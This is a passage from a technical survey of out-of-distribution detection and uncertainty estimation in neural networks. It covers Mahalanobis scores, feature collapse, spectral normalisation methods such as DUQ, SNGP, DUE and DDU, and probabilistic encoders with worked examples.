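The choice of encoder can affect OOD detection more than the choice of distance formula. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, Mahalanobis++ missed 73% of OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 19% with a small vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance missed 79% with the ResNet-18 and 26% with the transformer.

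Errors in the test data also affect these figures. Müller and Hein note that most of the OOD datasets contain some images of ImageNet classes, which a good detector should accept. Mahalanobis++ had a larger advantage over the ordinary version on NINCO, which contains no such images. Some of the familiar images are also mislabelled. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds a new set of difficult OOD images from verified labelling mistakes in ImageNet's validation data.

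### Local support and consistency across layers

The distance from a new representation to a class centre does not describe the region around the representation or how the representation formed. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (Kumar, Poggi and colleagues, 2025) combines three further measurements into a score for epistemic uncertainty in networks that detect pedestrians in video.

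The support measurement lets each of the 100 nearest stored representations push the new one away, with a force that shrinks with distance. If neighbours lie on all sides, the forces cancel. If they all lie on one side, the forces add up, which suggests that the new point is at the edge of the data. The geometry measurement checks whether the nearest representations spread out in many directions or only a few. The consistency measurement compares the features at four layers. For consecutive layers with features f_ℓ and f_ℓ₊₁, it computes

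1 − cos(f_ℓ, f_ℓ₊₁)

and averages the results. A high average means that the features change direction a lot between layers, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign of unfamiliarity.

Two of these formulas have weaknesses. At distance d, the force is about e^(−d)/d². Two neighbours on the same side exert a total force of about 0.74 at a distance of 1, but only 0.0005 at a distance of 5. So before normalisation, a very isolated input gets almost the same support score as one surrounded by neighbours. The cosine is hard to interpret because the same coordinate may not represent the same thing at two different layers.

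Kumar and colleagues classify Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean as aleatoric, because blur and occlusion move representations away from most of the data. Postels and colleagues classify a closely related score, the surprise, as epistemic. Neither label follows from the formula alone, because a blurred pedestrian and an unfamiliar one can both have unusual representations.

Only the Mahalanobis part tracked detection error, which measured how poorly the predicted box overlapped the true one. The correlation was 0.48 in one video with 2,878 detections. The epistemic score hardly changed with detection quality, but it fell steadily as the detector grew, from 0.57 for the smallest of five versions to 0.24 for the largest.

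The separation still helped to reduce computation. A controller used both scores to choose a small or large detector for each frame, and switched to a larger one mainly when the epistemic score was high. This took 58% less computation than always using the largest detector, and the overlap with the true boxes changed by only 0.4%. A controller that used a single combined score saved 45%. This is decent evidence that the epistemic score helps to decide when a larger network is worth using, but not that it predicts errors.

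### When distance does not mean unfamiliar

Li and colleagues argue that users want to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but a distance score only measures whether the input's features are far from the training features. In their clearest example, they showed dogs to the network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54. This overlap is called feature collapse, and methods such as Deep Deterministic Uncertainty try to prevent it during training.

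To find out how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from OOD representations, using labelled examples of both. No real detector has such labels, so they treated the remaining errors as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult near dataset, the classifier's error was above 5% even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the inputs that the linear one got wrong, so the true limit could be lower.

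A second source of error is that, for any given kind of OOD input, most features do not help detection. When Li and colleagues used OOD examples to select the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which kind of OOD input will arrive. Distance can even rank inputs backward when the features are useful. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026), Saghir found that a classifier trained on labels reached an AUROC of 0.64 on hate speech with features from a language model, while distance reached 0.44, below chance, with the same features.

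A perfect density would not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

p(z | OOD) / p(z | familiar)

and a density fitted to the training data gives only the denominator. Suppose a single feature follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for familiar inputs, and one with mean 2 and variance 1 for OOD inputs. The values 2 and −2 have the same familiar density, so a density score cannot separate them. But the ratio is e² ≈ 7.4 at 2 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.002 at −2. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee results better than chance without some assumption about which OOD inputs matter.

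Li and colleagues also show that a better fit can make detection worse. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. The mixture's fit to the familiar data grew worse, but its detection of OOD images improved at every step.

### The familiarity hypothesis

An earlier explanation for the weakness of distance scores is that a network learns features that help to recognise its training classes, and training does not select for features of unseen objects. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the better detectors of new classes respond mainly to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

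Researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes activated about ten features above a fixed level, while images from the other four activated only about six. In another experiment, the researchers blurred the objects in photographs to find which features responded to the object rather than the background. They then examined the new-class image with the lowest top logit. Missing features that normally support the predicted class lowered that logit by 6.2 compared with a typical familiar image, while all other feature changes lowered it by only 1.3.

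The hypothesis led to three predictions, and the experiments supported each of them:

- The highest logit should detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance, because it uses only the features relevant to each class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.88 for the highest logit and 0.60 for Mahalanobis distance.
- Hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the familiar objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54.
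- Training on additional classes should help, because it creates more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class task raised the AUROC of the highest logit from 0.76 to 0.89.

Results from newer networks have weakened the evidence for the first prediction. Representations with fewer active features tend to be shorter, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance fails on short representations. In Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 networks, the highest logit missed 49% of OOD images on average, while Mahalanobis++ missed 35%. The tasks also differed, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that part of the original gap came from not accounting for differences in length.

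The other two results still matter for anyone who uses these scores. A partly hidden cat may activate few cat features and count as new even if the network labels it correctly. A photograph with a familiar object next to a new one can activate all the usual features, so the new object goes unnoticed. New classes that closely resemble the training classes are also likely to pass as familiar with high confidence. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

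### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the network's errors on familiar inputs and reject many unfamiliar ones that the network would get right. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a network to handle a noisy photograph or a scan from a new hospital rather than reject it.

How closely unfamiliarity and error are linked depends on what has changed. If the input belongs to a new class, like the dog, every available label is wrong, so detecting the input also detects an error. If only the lighting or the camera has changed, the label may well be right. Postels and colleagues therefore argue that an epistemic score should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the network performs worse, and that OOD detection alone is not an adequate test. The surprise at late layers did reasonably well by this standard, since it rose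 as rotation and noise reduced accuracy. The correlation of 0.48 in Kumar and colleagues' pedestrian study is further evidence that distance can carry information about errors.

Tuning a network for OOD detection can obscure this link. Postels and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded the network for keeping enough information to reconstruct its input. This improved detection of OOD images and left the accuracy curve for gradually changed images almost the same. But the uncertainty estimates for those images rose with the weight given to the new objective, and the accuracy curve could not be used to tell which weight was right.

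Flagging unfamiliar inputs can also be useful even if it does not predict errors. Accuracy on familiar test data is weak evidence of accuracy on inputs from another source, so a large distance is a good reason to check an answer, even if the answer turns out to be correct. The general proof by Zhang and colleagues is less discouraging in practice, because users can often say which changes they expect. Broad training also helps, and Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection.

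A small distance is much weaker evidence that an answer is safe, because the encoder may have merged the input with familiar ones or the head may be wrong. Combining distance with output confidence may help. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis score to the softmax probability, which improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

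## Feature collapse and attempts to prevent it

Distance and density scores fail when the encoder places an unfamiliar input among the training representations. Several methods try to prevent this by constraining the encoder during training so that distant inputs get distant representations. These methods have often detected unfamiliar images well, but the mathematical guarantee behind them is very weak and may not be the reason they work.

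### Why classifiers lose information

Training rewards a classifier only for telling the training classes apart, so the encoder can discard any information that does not help with this. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort et al., 2020) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, which both follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a few random errors. The best classifier uses only x₁, so the encoder can discard x₂. If it does, the input (1, 1000) gets the same representation as (1, 0), even though (1, 1000) lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the training data. Whether this is a fault depends on what x₂ measures. Ignoring a value of 1,000 would be a mistake if x₂ were a medical test result, but not if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

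Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a more general version for training data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays. If the encoder compresses its input as far as it can without losing information about the labels, the representation keeps no information about the domain. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help to reject a photograph of a cat, but the encoder discards this information because it does not help to tell one disease from another. The proof assumes that the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class. Real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly, but the loss can still be severe. Networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images.

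The two-moons problem shows the same effect in two dimensions. The training points form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. An encoder can classify them with a single number, the distance above or below the curve that separates the crescents. A point on the upper crescent that lies 0.4 above the curve gets the representation 0.4. If the curve is extended far beyond the crescents, a point 0.4 above it there gets the same representation, even though it has no training data nearby.

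Trained networks behave similarly. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a 12-layer network on the two-moons dataset, with an output layer that measures distance from the training representations. Its uncertainty still depended strongly on distance from the boundary between the classes, probably because the earlier layers had discarded other information about the input. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on two round clusters, then passed a grid of points through it. The encoder compressed the plane almost into a line and mapped a point from a region without training data onto one of the classes.

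### Neural collapse

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with neural collapse, which happens late in training, when the classifier already labels the training data correctly but its loss is still falling. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) list four signs of neural collapse in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equal in length and separated by equal angles. The head's weights line up with the class means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

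Neural collapse gives training examples of the same class almost the same representation, which is different from feature collapse, where clearly different inputs are represented alike. If all cats share almost the same representation, a dog is easy to detect as long as its representation is somewhere else. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) shows that under neural collapse and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the representations of OOD classes move towards the origin rather than joining a class cluster. However, the analysis treats a class as OOD only if the classifier's average output for it is spread evenly over the training classes, which excludes dogs that the network confidently labels as cats.

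The two effects may still share a cause. An encoder that gives all cats the same representation must ignore the differences between cats, and some of those differences may also distinguish cats from dogs.

### Keeping distances within bounds

The usual remedy is to require that the encoder neither shrink nor stretch distances too much:

K₁·d(x, x′) ≤ d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ K₂·d(x, x′)

Here K₁ and K₂ are positive constants, and each d measures distance in its own space. An encoder that satisfies both inequalities for all pairs of inputs is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the representation, which would make generalisation hard. If K₁ is 0.5 and K₂ is 2, two images at a distance of 10 must have representations between 5 and 20 apart.

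One way to encourage this is a gradient penalty, which van Amersfoort and colleagues used in a method called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). The gradient of a function measures how quickly its output changes with the input. The training loss gets an extra term,

λ·(‖∇F(x)‖² − 1)²

where F(x) is the sum of the network's class scores and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This discourages gradients that are too small as well as gradients that are too large. A penalty on large gradients alone is not enough, since a constant function would satisfy it. On two moons, a network with this one-sided penalty was still certain about some regions far from the data.

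Even the two-sided penalty does not enforce a lower bound. The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so its penalty is zero, but it ignores x₂. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty has no effect on sensitivity at right angles to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it helps speculative.

Spectral normalisation is faster and usually easier to train. It applies to networks made of residual blocks, such as ResNets, in which each block adds a correction to its input:

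h_ℓ(x) = x + g_ℓ(x)

If the residual branch g_ℓ has a Lipschitz constant of α, it multiplies distances by at most α. For two inputs a distance d apart, the skip connection preserves that distance, and the branch's outputs are at most αd apart. The block adds the two, so its outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. If α is below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output.

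To keep α small, the method limits each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, it estimates the norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen bound. If the norm is 3 and the bound is 0.9, it multiplies every weight by 0.3.

### How weak the guarantee is

The factors multiply across blocks, so with L blocks the bounds are K₁ = (1 − α)^L and K₂ = (1 + α)^L. If α is 0.9 and there are ten blocks, K₁ is 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, and K₂ is 1.9¹⁰, or about 613. Two images at a distance of 10 may then have representations only a billionth apart, a difference that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would lose, so the features can collapse in practice even though the encoder satisfies the condition.

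A smaller α gives a better guarantee. With α at 0.1, the distance between two inputs stays between 0.35 and 2.6 times its original value after ten blocks. But each block can then change its input only slightly, and Liu and colleagues warn that a tight bound makes the network less expressive. For their image classifier, they set the bound on the spectral norm to 6, because tighter limits on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. Once α reaches 1, the guarantee no longer provides a positive lower bound on distances. For example, the branch g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and its block outputs zero for every input.

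Batch normalisation layers, which rescale the features, can also stretch distances. They had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in the ResNets that van Amersfoort and colleagues examined for their 2021 paper, so the researchers extended the limit to these layers. This bounds the stretching but does not restore the lower bound.

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, raise a more basic objection. They prove that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz, so almost no image classifier can be. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, so at any image there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a very small step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many such steps can lead far from the original image. If the steps have length ε and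 cover a total distance C, the features change only by an amount proportional to Cε, which approaches zero as ε does.

One reply is that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Liu and colleagues note that an encoder can approximately preserve distances between data points even after a large reduction in dimension. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers all possible inputs. But an uncertainty method has to deal with inputs that differ from the training data, and these may fall outside the part of the space where the encoder preserves distances.

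Smith and colleagues offer another explanation of why spectral normalisation works. ResNets reduce the size of an image by keeping only some grid positions, such as every second one. This destroys fine patterns but keeps coarse ones, such as large shapes and gradual changes in brightness. They prove that a residual block with α below 1 preserves distances between the coarse versions of two images if the difference between the images is mainly coarse. A network that halves the resolution twice can keep patterns up to a quarter of the original maximum frequency. The proof for a whole network still needs α below 1, and it also requires the difference to stay mainly coarse at every layer, which they could not establish.

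### Four methods and their scores

The best-known methods all need only one pass through one network, but they differ in how they constrain the encoder and how they turn its representations into an uncertainty score.

DUQ learns a centre for each class and replaces the softmax with a kernel, a measure of similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the representation moves away from the centre. Its score is the similarity to the nearest centre. In the original experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of 0.906 and an ensemble of five reached 0.933, so DUQ without the penalty was worse at detection than an ordinary network. When clothing was the familiar data and digits the unfamiliar, the penalty hardly helped, and larger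 penalties made detection worse.

DUQ is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that initial attempts to train a good DUQ model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet failed. It names the gradient penalty as the suspected cause and replaces it with spectral normalisation, which works when the other settings are chosen carefully.

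The method of Liu and colleagues, called SNGP, combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process as the output layer. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here it treats the outputs for two inputs as related if their representations are close, with a correlation of

exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2)

before any data. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.0003 at a distance of 4. Far from all training representations, the data say almost nothing about the output, so its variance returns to the original value of 1. To make this affordable, SNGP replaces the Gaussian process with a Bayesian linear layer on 1,024 random cosine functions of the representation.

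Liu and colleagues tested spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process separately and together, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking. The area was 0.835 for an ordinary network, 0.859 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.887 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.905 with both. Spectral normalisation helped, but the bi-Lipschitz guarantee cannot explain the gain, because it requires a norm bound below 1 and the bound here was 6.

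The same pattern appeared when BERT, a language model, was used to detect requests that a chatbot does not support. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary model, 0.941 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.969 with both components. The researchers normalised only one layer, near the output, because they found that BERT's pretraining already preserved distances between sentences well.

DUE, the method from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 paper, also combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, but it summarises the training data with a small set of learned points (ten were enough for CIFAR-10). This avoids a fault in SNGP's approximation, whose uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even in regions with no data. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty in a gap in the data was high after training on 1,000 points, but the same as elsewhere after training on a million.

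The DUE paper also explains why an encoder may collapse features when trained jointly with a Gaussian process. The training objective penalizes the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between training points. For two points with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It falls from 1.21 when the points are unrelated to 0.21 when their representations coincide, so merging them lowers the penalty.

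With the constraint, DUE detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.876 for a similar method without it. Another Gaussian process method improved from 0.498, which is roughly chance, to 0.959 when the constraint was added. But the unconstrained models used VGG-19, a network without residual connections, and the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet, so some or all of the difference may come from the architecture.

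*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) presents DDU, the simplest of the four methods. DDU trains an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian to the representations of each class. It uses the density under the resulting mixture as the epistemic score and the softmax entropy as the aleatoric score. The table gives the paper's AUROCs for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

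| Method | Constraint on the encoder | Score for unfamiliarity | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | entropy of the output | 0.944 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | gradient penalty | similarity to nearest centre | 0.937 | 0.859 |
| SNGP | spectral normalisation | entropy of the output | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| DDU | spectral normalisation | density of the representation | 0.979 | 0.913 |
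| Ensemble of five | none | entropy of the averaged output | 0.977 | 0.921 |

DDU matched the ensemble on house numbers with about a fifth of the computation, and came close to it on CIFAR-100. Much of DDU's advantage on house numbers probably comes from its score, since SNGP has the same kind of constraint but did no better there than the ordinary network.

Mukhoti and colleagues argued that the constraint matters by training networks on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and testing them on pictures of clothing. The densities of digits and clothing overlapped for two networks without residual connections, but not for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation. When Jimenez and Katzfuss repeated this test, a ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 0.99 both with and without spectral normalisation, while VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached 0.93. The difference in this test therefore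 came from the architecture. Spectral normalisation also made the softmax entropy worse at separating ambiguous digits from clear ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.84.

### Finding errors under gradual change

A score that detects house numbers may still miss the network's mistakes. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), using images that grow gradually worse. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the CIFAR test images, each at five levels of severity. They also had the network label every pixel in simulated street scenes with different sunlight and rain. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones.

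| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| SNGP | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DDU density | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

SNGP beat softmax entropy on the corrupted photographs and matched it on the street images. DDU's density did much worse than softmax entropy on every task, and slightly worse than chance on the street images, although the networks were about equally accurate. DUQ scored 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but failed to train on the other two tasks.

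Postels and colleagues suggest that SNGP did better because its score comes from its predictions. A density does not reflect how close a representation is to the boundary between two classes, so it gives a low uncertainty score to a typical-looking image that the network finds hard to label. The difference arises partly because DDU's density is not meant to be used alone for this purpose, since DDU also provides the softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs. But for finding errors in bad weather, the network's ordinary output would still work better than the density.

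The researchers also tested whether stronger constraints give better scores, as they should if these methods work by preserving distances. They trained small networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well each score ranked errors. For DUQ, stronger penalties went with worse rankings (correlation −0.83). For the two methods with spectral normalisation, the correlations were moderate and had opposite signs (0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU). Only the earlier method that trains the network to reconstruct its input showed a clear benefit (0.76).

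These networks had only three hidden layers of 100 units, so the results may not apply to large ResNets. The results still count against the standard explanation. Together with the gains from spectral normalisation at a bound of 6, they suggest that the constraint sometimes improves the features in ways largely unrelated to guaranteed distances.

### Reading an earlier layer

If the last layer has collapsed but an earlier one has not, a user can take the representation from the earlier layer instead of retraining the network. Probabilistic skip connections, the method of Jimenez and Katzfuss, use two measures of neural collapse to choose the layer. The first is the variance within classes as a share of the total variance, and the second is the accuracy of a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean. The method uses the most accurate layer whose share of within-class variance is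 above 0.2.

Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 on a single feature, so the variance between the classes is 1. If the standard deviation within each class is also 1, the ratio of within-class variance to total variance is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the layer has not collapsed. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the ratio is 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, and the method would search for an earlier layer.

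Activations at an earlier layer often have many more dimensions, so the method projects them onto fewer dimensions. It then fits a Gaussian to each class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a Bayesian linear model to predict the labels. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation kept the ratio above 0.2 until the final layer. Without it, several earlier layers still had a ratio above 0.2 and accuracy close to that of the full network.

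In the digits and clothing test, reading an earlier layer raised the AUROC of VGG-16 from 0.93 to 1.0, while that of ResNet-18 stayed at 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the added connection made a Wide ResNet much better calibrated on familiar images. The average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 0.023 to 0.005, while its accuracy fell only from 96.0% to 95.8%. Spectral normalisation left the gap almost unchanged, at 0.022.

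This is good evidence that useful information can survive in an ordinary network, although clothing is easy to tell from digits. A more general weakness is that the rule for choosing the layer uses only familiar data, so it shows whether the cats still differ from one another, but not whether the dogs are separate from the cats. The best layer can also depend on the kind of unfamiliar image, as in the first study by Postels and colleagues.

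### Whether image distance is worth preserving

The bound from spectral normalisation uses Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how different two images look. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by adding 0.1 to all 3,072 values moves it a distance of 5.5. Changing a three-by-three square from black to white moves it only 5.2, even if the square covers an animal's eye. Photographs of a dog and a cat in the same pose may also be closer by this measure than two photographs of the same cat.

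Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually preserve more meaningful distances. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in pixels from having large effects, and the lower bound prevents the encoder from ignoring important changes. But the bounds do not distinguish important changes from unimportant ones of the same size. An encoder that copied the image would satisfy them with K₁ = K₂ = 1, but would be useless for classifying photographs. A useful encoder has to greatly shrink some distances, such as those caused by different lighting, and a lower bound loose enough to allow this also allows the encoder to merge images of a cat and a dog. Postels and colleagues likewise suspect that constraint and performance are only weakly related because pixel distance is not meaningful for images.

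*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network with both bounds built into its structure, and uses it in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. Even with these bounds guaranteed, the designer must choose which distance to preserve. The result on coarse patterns by Smith and colleagues partly supports preserving pixel distance, since large shapes and colours often matter, but it offers little support when the difference lies in fine detail, such as the texture of an animal's fur.

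Distance may be better at detecting images from other domains when the features come from broad pretraining. Yang and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour distance in the features of DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a wide range of images, without training it further on their specialised datasets. This method missed 0.9% of images from other domains, compared with 38.9% for a pretrained ResNet-50 after further training on the specialised data. But it missed 79.7% of images from new classes in the same domain, compared with 61.8% for the ResNet.

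The researchers therefore combine two encoders. The pretrained one first rejects images whose distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images, and a detector based on the specialised encoder checks the rest. The first check catches a photograph of a cat among X-rays. But a new disease in an ordinary X-ray would usually pass it, and detecting the disease would then depend on features the specialised encoder learned for telling other diseases apart.

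## Encoders that output a distribution

A probabilistic encoder maps each input to a distribution over possible representations, usually a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and covariance Σ(x), whereas an ordinary encoder maps it to a single point even if the input is too blurred to place exactly. A sharp photograph of a cat should get a narrow distribution, and a blurred one that could show a cat or a dog should get a wide one. Computing this spread takes only one pass through one network, unlike estimating a variance by sampling the network's weights. The spread usually grows when an image is cropped, partly hidden or ambiguous, but it doesn't necessarily grow when the image is unlike the training data.

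### Training with random samples

Most of these encoders use a diagonal covariance, so an encoder with 512 features outputs 512 means and 512 variances. During training, the head receives a random sample z from the distribution. This causes a difficulty, because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, and a random draw has no derivative. The reparameterisation trick, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, draws the noise separately:

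z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1)

The noise ε does not depend on the weights, so z changes smoothly with μ and σ. If μ is 1, σ is 0.5 and the sampled ε is −0.6, then z is 0.7. Raising μ by 0.1 would raise z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 would lower z by 0.06. If the loss grows by 2 for each unit of z, its derivative is 2 with respect to μ and −1.2 with respect to σ.

Training an encoder only to predict well tends to push its variance toward zero. For example, if the loss is the squared distance from z to a target t, the average loss over samples of z is (μ − t)² + σ², which is lowest when σ is zero.

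### The variational information bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues proposed in 2016, adds a penalty that keeps the variance from vanishing. For each input, the loss is

E[−log q(y | z)] + β·KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1))

The first term is the prediction error, averaged over samples of z, where q(y | z) is the probability that the head gives to the correct label. The second term is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the input's distribution is from a standard normal. For one feature, it is

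KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

For a feature with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the divergence is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). An input with 512 such features has a divergence of about 419 nats, which adds 0.042 to the loss if β is 0.0001.

The divergence is zero only if μ is 0 and σ is 1. A feature with these values for every input carries no information about the input, so β controls how strongly the encoder is penalized for keeping information. The divergence increases when the variance is very small or very large. With μ = 1, it is 0.5 nats at σ = 1, 2.3 at σ = 0.1 and 3.4 at σ = 3. *MedProbCLIP* (2026), a system that matches chest X-rays with written reports, uses this penalty to stop the variances from growing without limit. *Distribution-Alignment Bridge for Uncertainty-Aware Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2026) also limits the variances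 directly, by clipping their logarithms to between −6 and 2.

We can work out what the variance measures in a simple case. Suppose that noise with variance σ² in one feature raises the prediction error by cσ². The total loss is then lowest at

σ² = β / (β + 2c)

If β is 0.1, a feature with c = 1 gets a variance of about 0.05, and one with c = 0.01 gets about 0.83. The variance is small when the prediction depends on the exact value of the feature and close to 1 when it does not. The variance can reflect ambiguity in the input, but the formula has no term for how familiar the input is.

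### Hedged embeddings

Oh, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Uncertainty with Hedged Instance Embedding*, applied the bottleneck to the problem of deciding whether two images show the same thing. (An embedding is another name for a representation, especially one meant for comparing inputs.) Their encoder outputs a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians for each image. For two sampled points z₁ and z₂, the probability of a match is

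p(match | z₁, z₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(a‖z₁ − z₂‖ − b))

where training also sets a and b. The uncertainty score is the probability that two samples from the same image's distribution do not match each other. The wider the distribution, the higher this probability.

The researchers made images of two or three handwritten digits and hid part of some digits behind black rectangles. Suppose the first digit of an image could be a 1 or a 4, so the image shows either 17 or 47. In training, this image matches clear images of 17 half the time and clear images of 47 the other half. Suppose also that the match probability is 0.9 if the encoder places the image at a point near the right cluster and 0.1 if it places it near the wrong one. An encoder that always places the image near the 17 cluster has an average loss of ½(−ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 1.20.

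An encoder that places half of its samples near each cluster has the same average loss of 1.20 under the objective of Oh and colleagues, because the objective takes the logarithm for each sample before averaging. Hedging therefore doesn't change the average loss, so the divergence penalty has to make the encoder favour a wide distribution.

An experiment without the penalty partly supports this explanation. With three digits and three features, the uncertainty score had almost no rank correlation with accuracy when β was 0 (−0.08 for clear images and 0.18 for partly hidden ones). When β was 0.0001, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.55. With two digits and two features, however, the score worked about as well without the penalty as with it. β also has to be chosen carefully, because at 0.000001 the distributions shrank almost to points, and at 0.01 they all approached the same standard normal.

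Hedging also made the representations more useful. With two digits and two features, the researchers identified each clear image from its five nearest neighbours among partly hidden images. Accuracy rose from 58.3% with ordinary points to 76.0% with Gaussians. With three digits and four features, which gave the encoder more room, accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 81.6%. The uncertainty score also worked on photographs of cats and dogs without artificial damage, where the task was to judge whether two pictures showed the same animal. When the researchers grouped pairs of photographs by uncertainty, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was −0.995.

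### A proof for ambiguous images

It is hard to check whether a learned variance is correct, because nobody can observe an image's true representation. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) assume that each image comes from a hidden vector through a random process that can lose information, for example by blurring or cropping. Several hidden vectors could have produced the same blurred image, and a correct encoder, by their definition, outputs the distribution over those vectors.

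Their method, MCInfoNCE, extends a common form of contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of similar inputs together and pushes those of dissimilar inputs apart. All representations have length 1. Each distribution has a mean direction μ(x) and a concentration κ(x), which is higher when the distribution is narrower. Apart from a constant, the loss for an image with one similar partner and M dissimilar ones is

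−log E[ e^{s(z, z⁺)} / (e^{s(z, z⁺)} + Σₘ e^{s(z, zₘ)}) ]

where z⁺ is a sample for the similar partner, zₘ is a sample for the m-th dissimilar one, and s is a constant times the cosine similarity. If s is 2 for the similar partner and 0 for each of two dissimilar ones, the fraction is 7.39/9.39 = 0.79.

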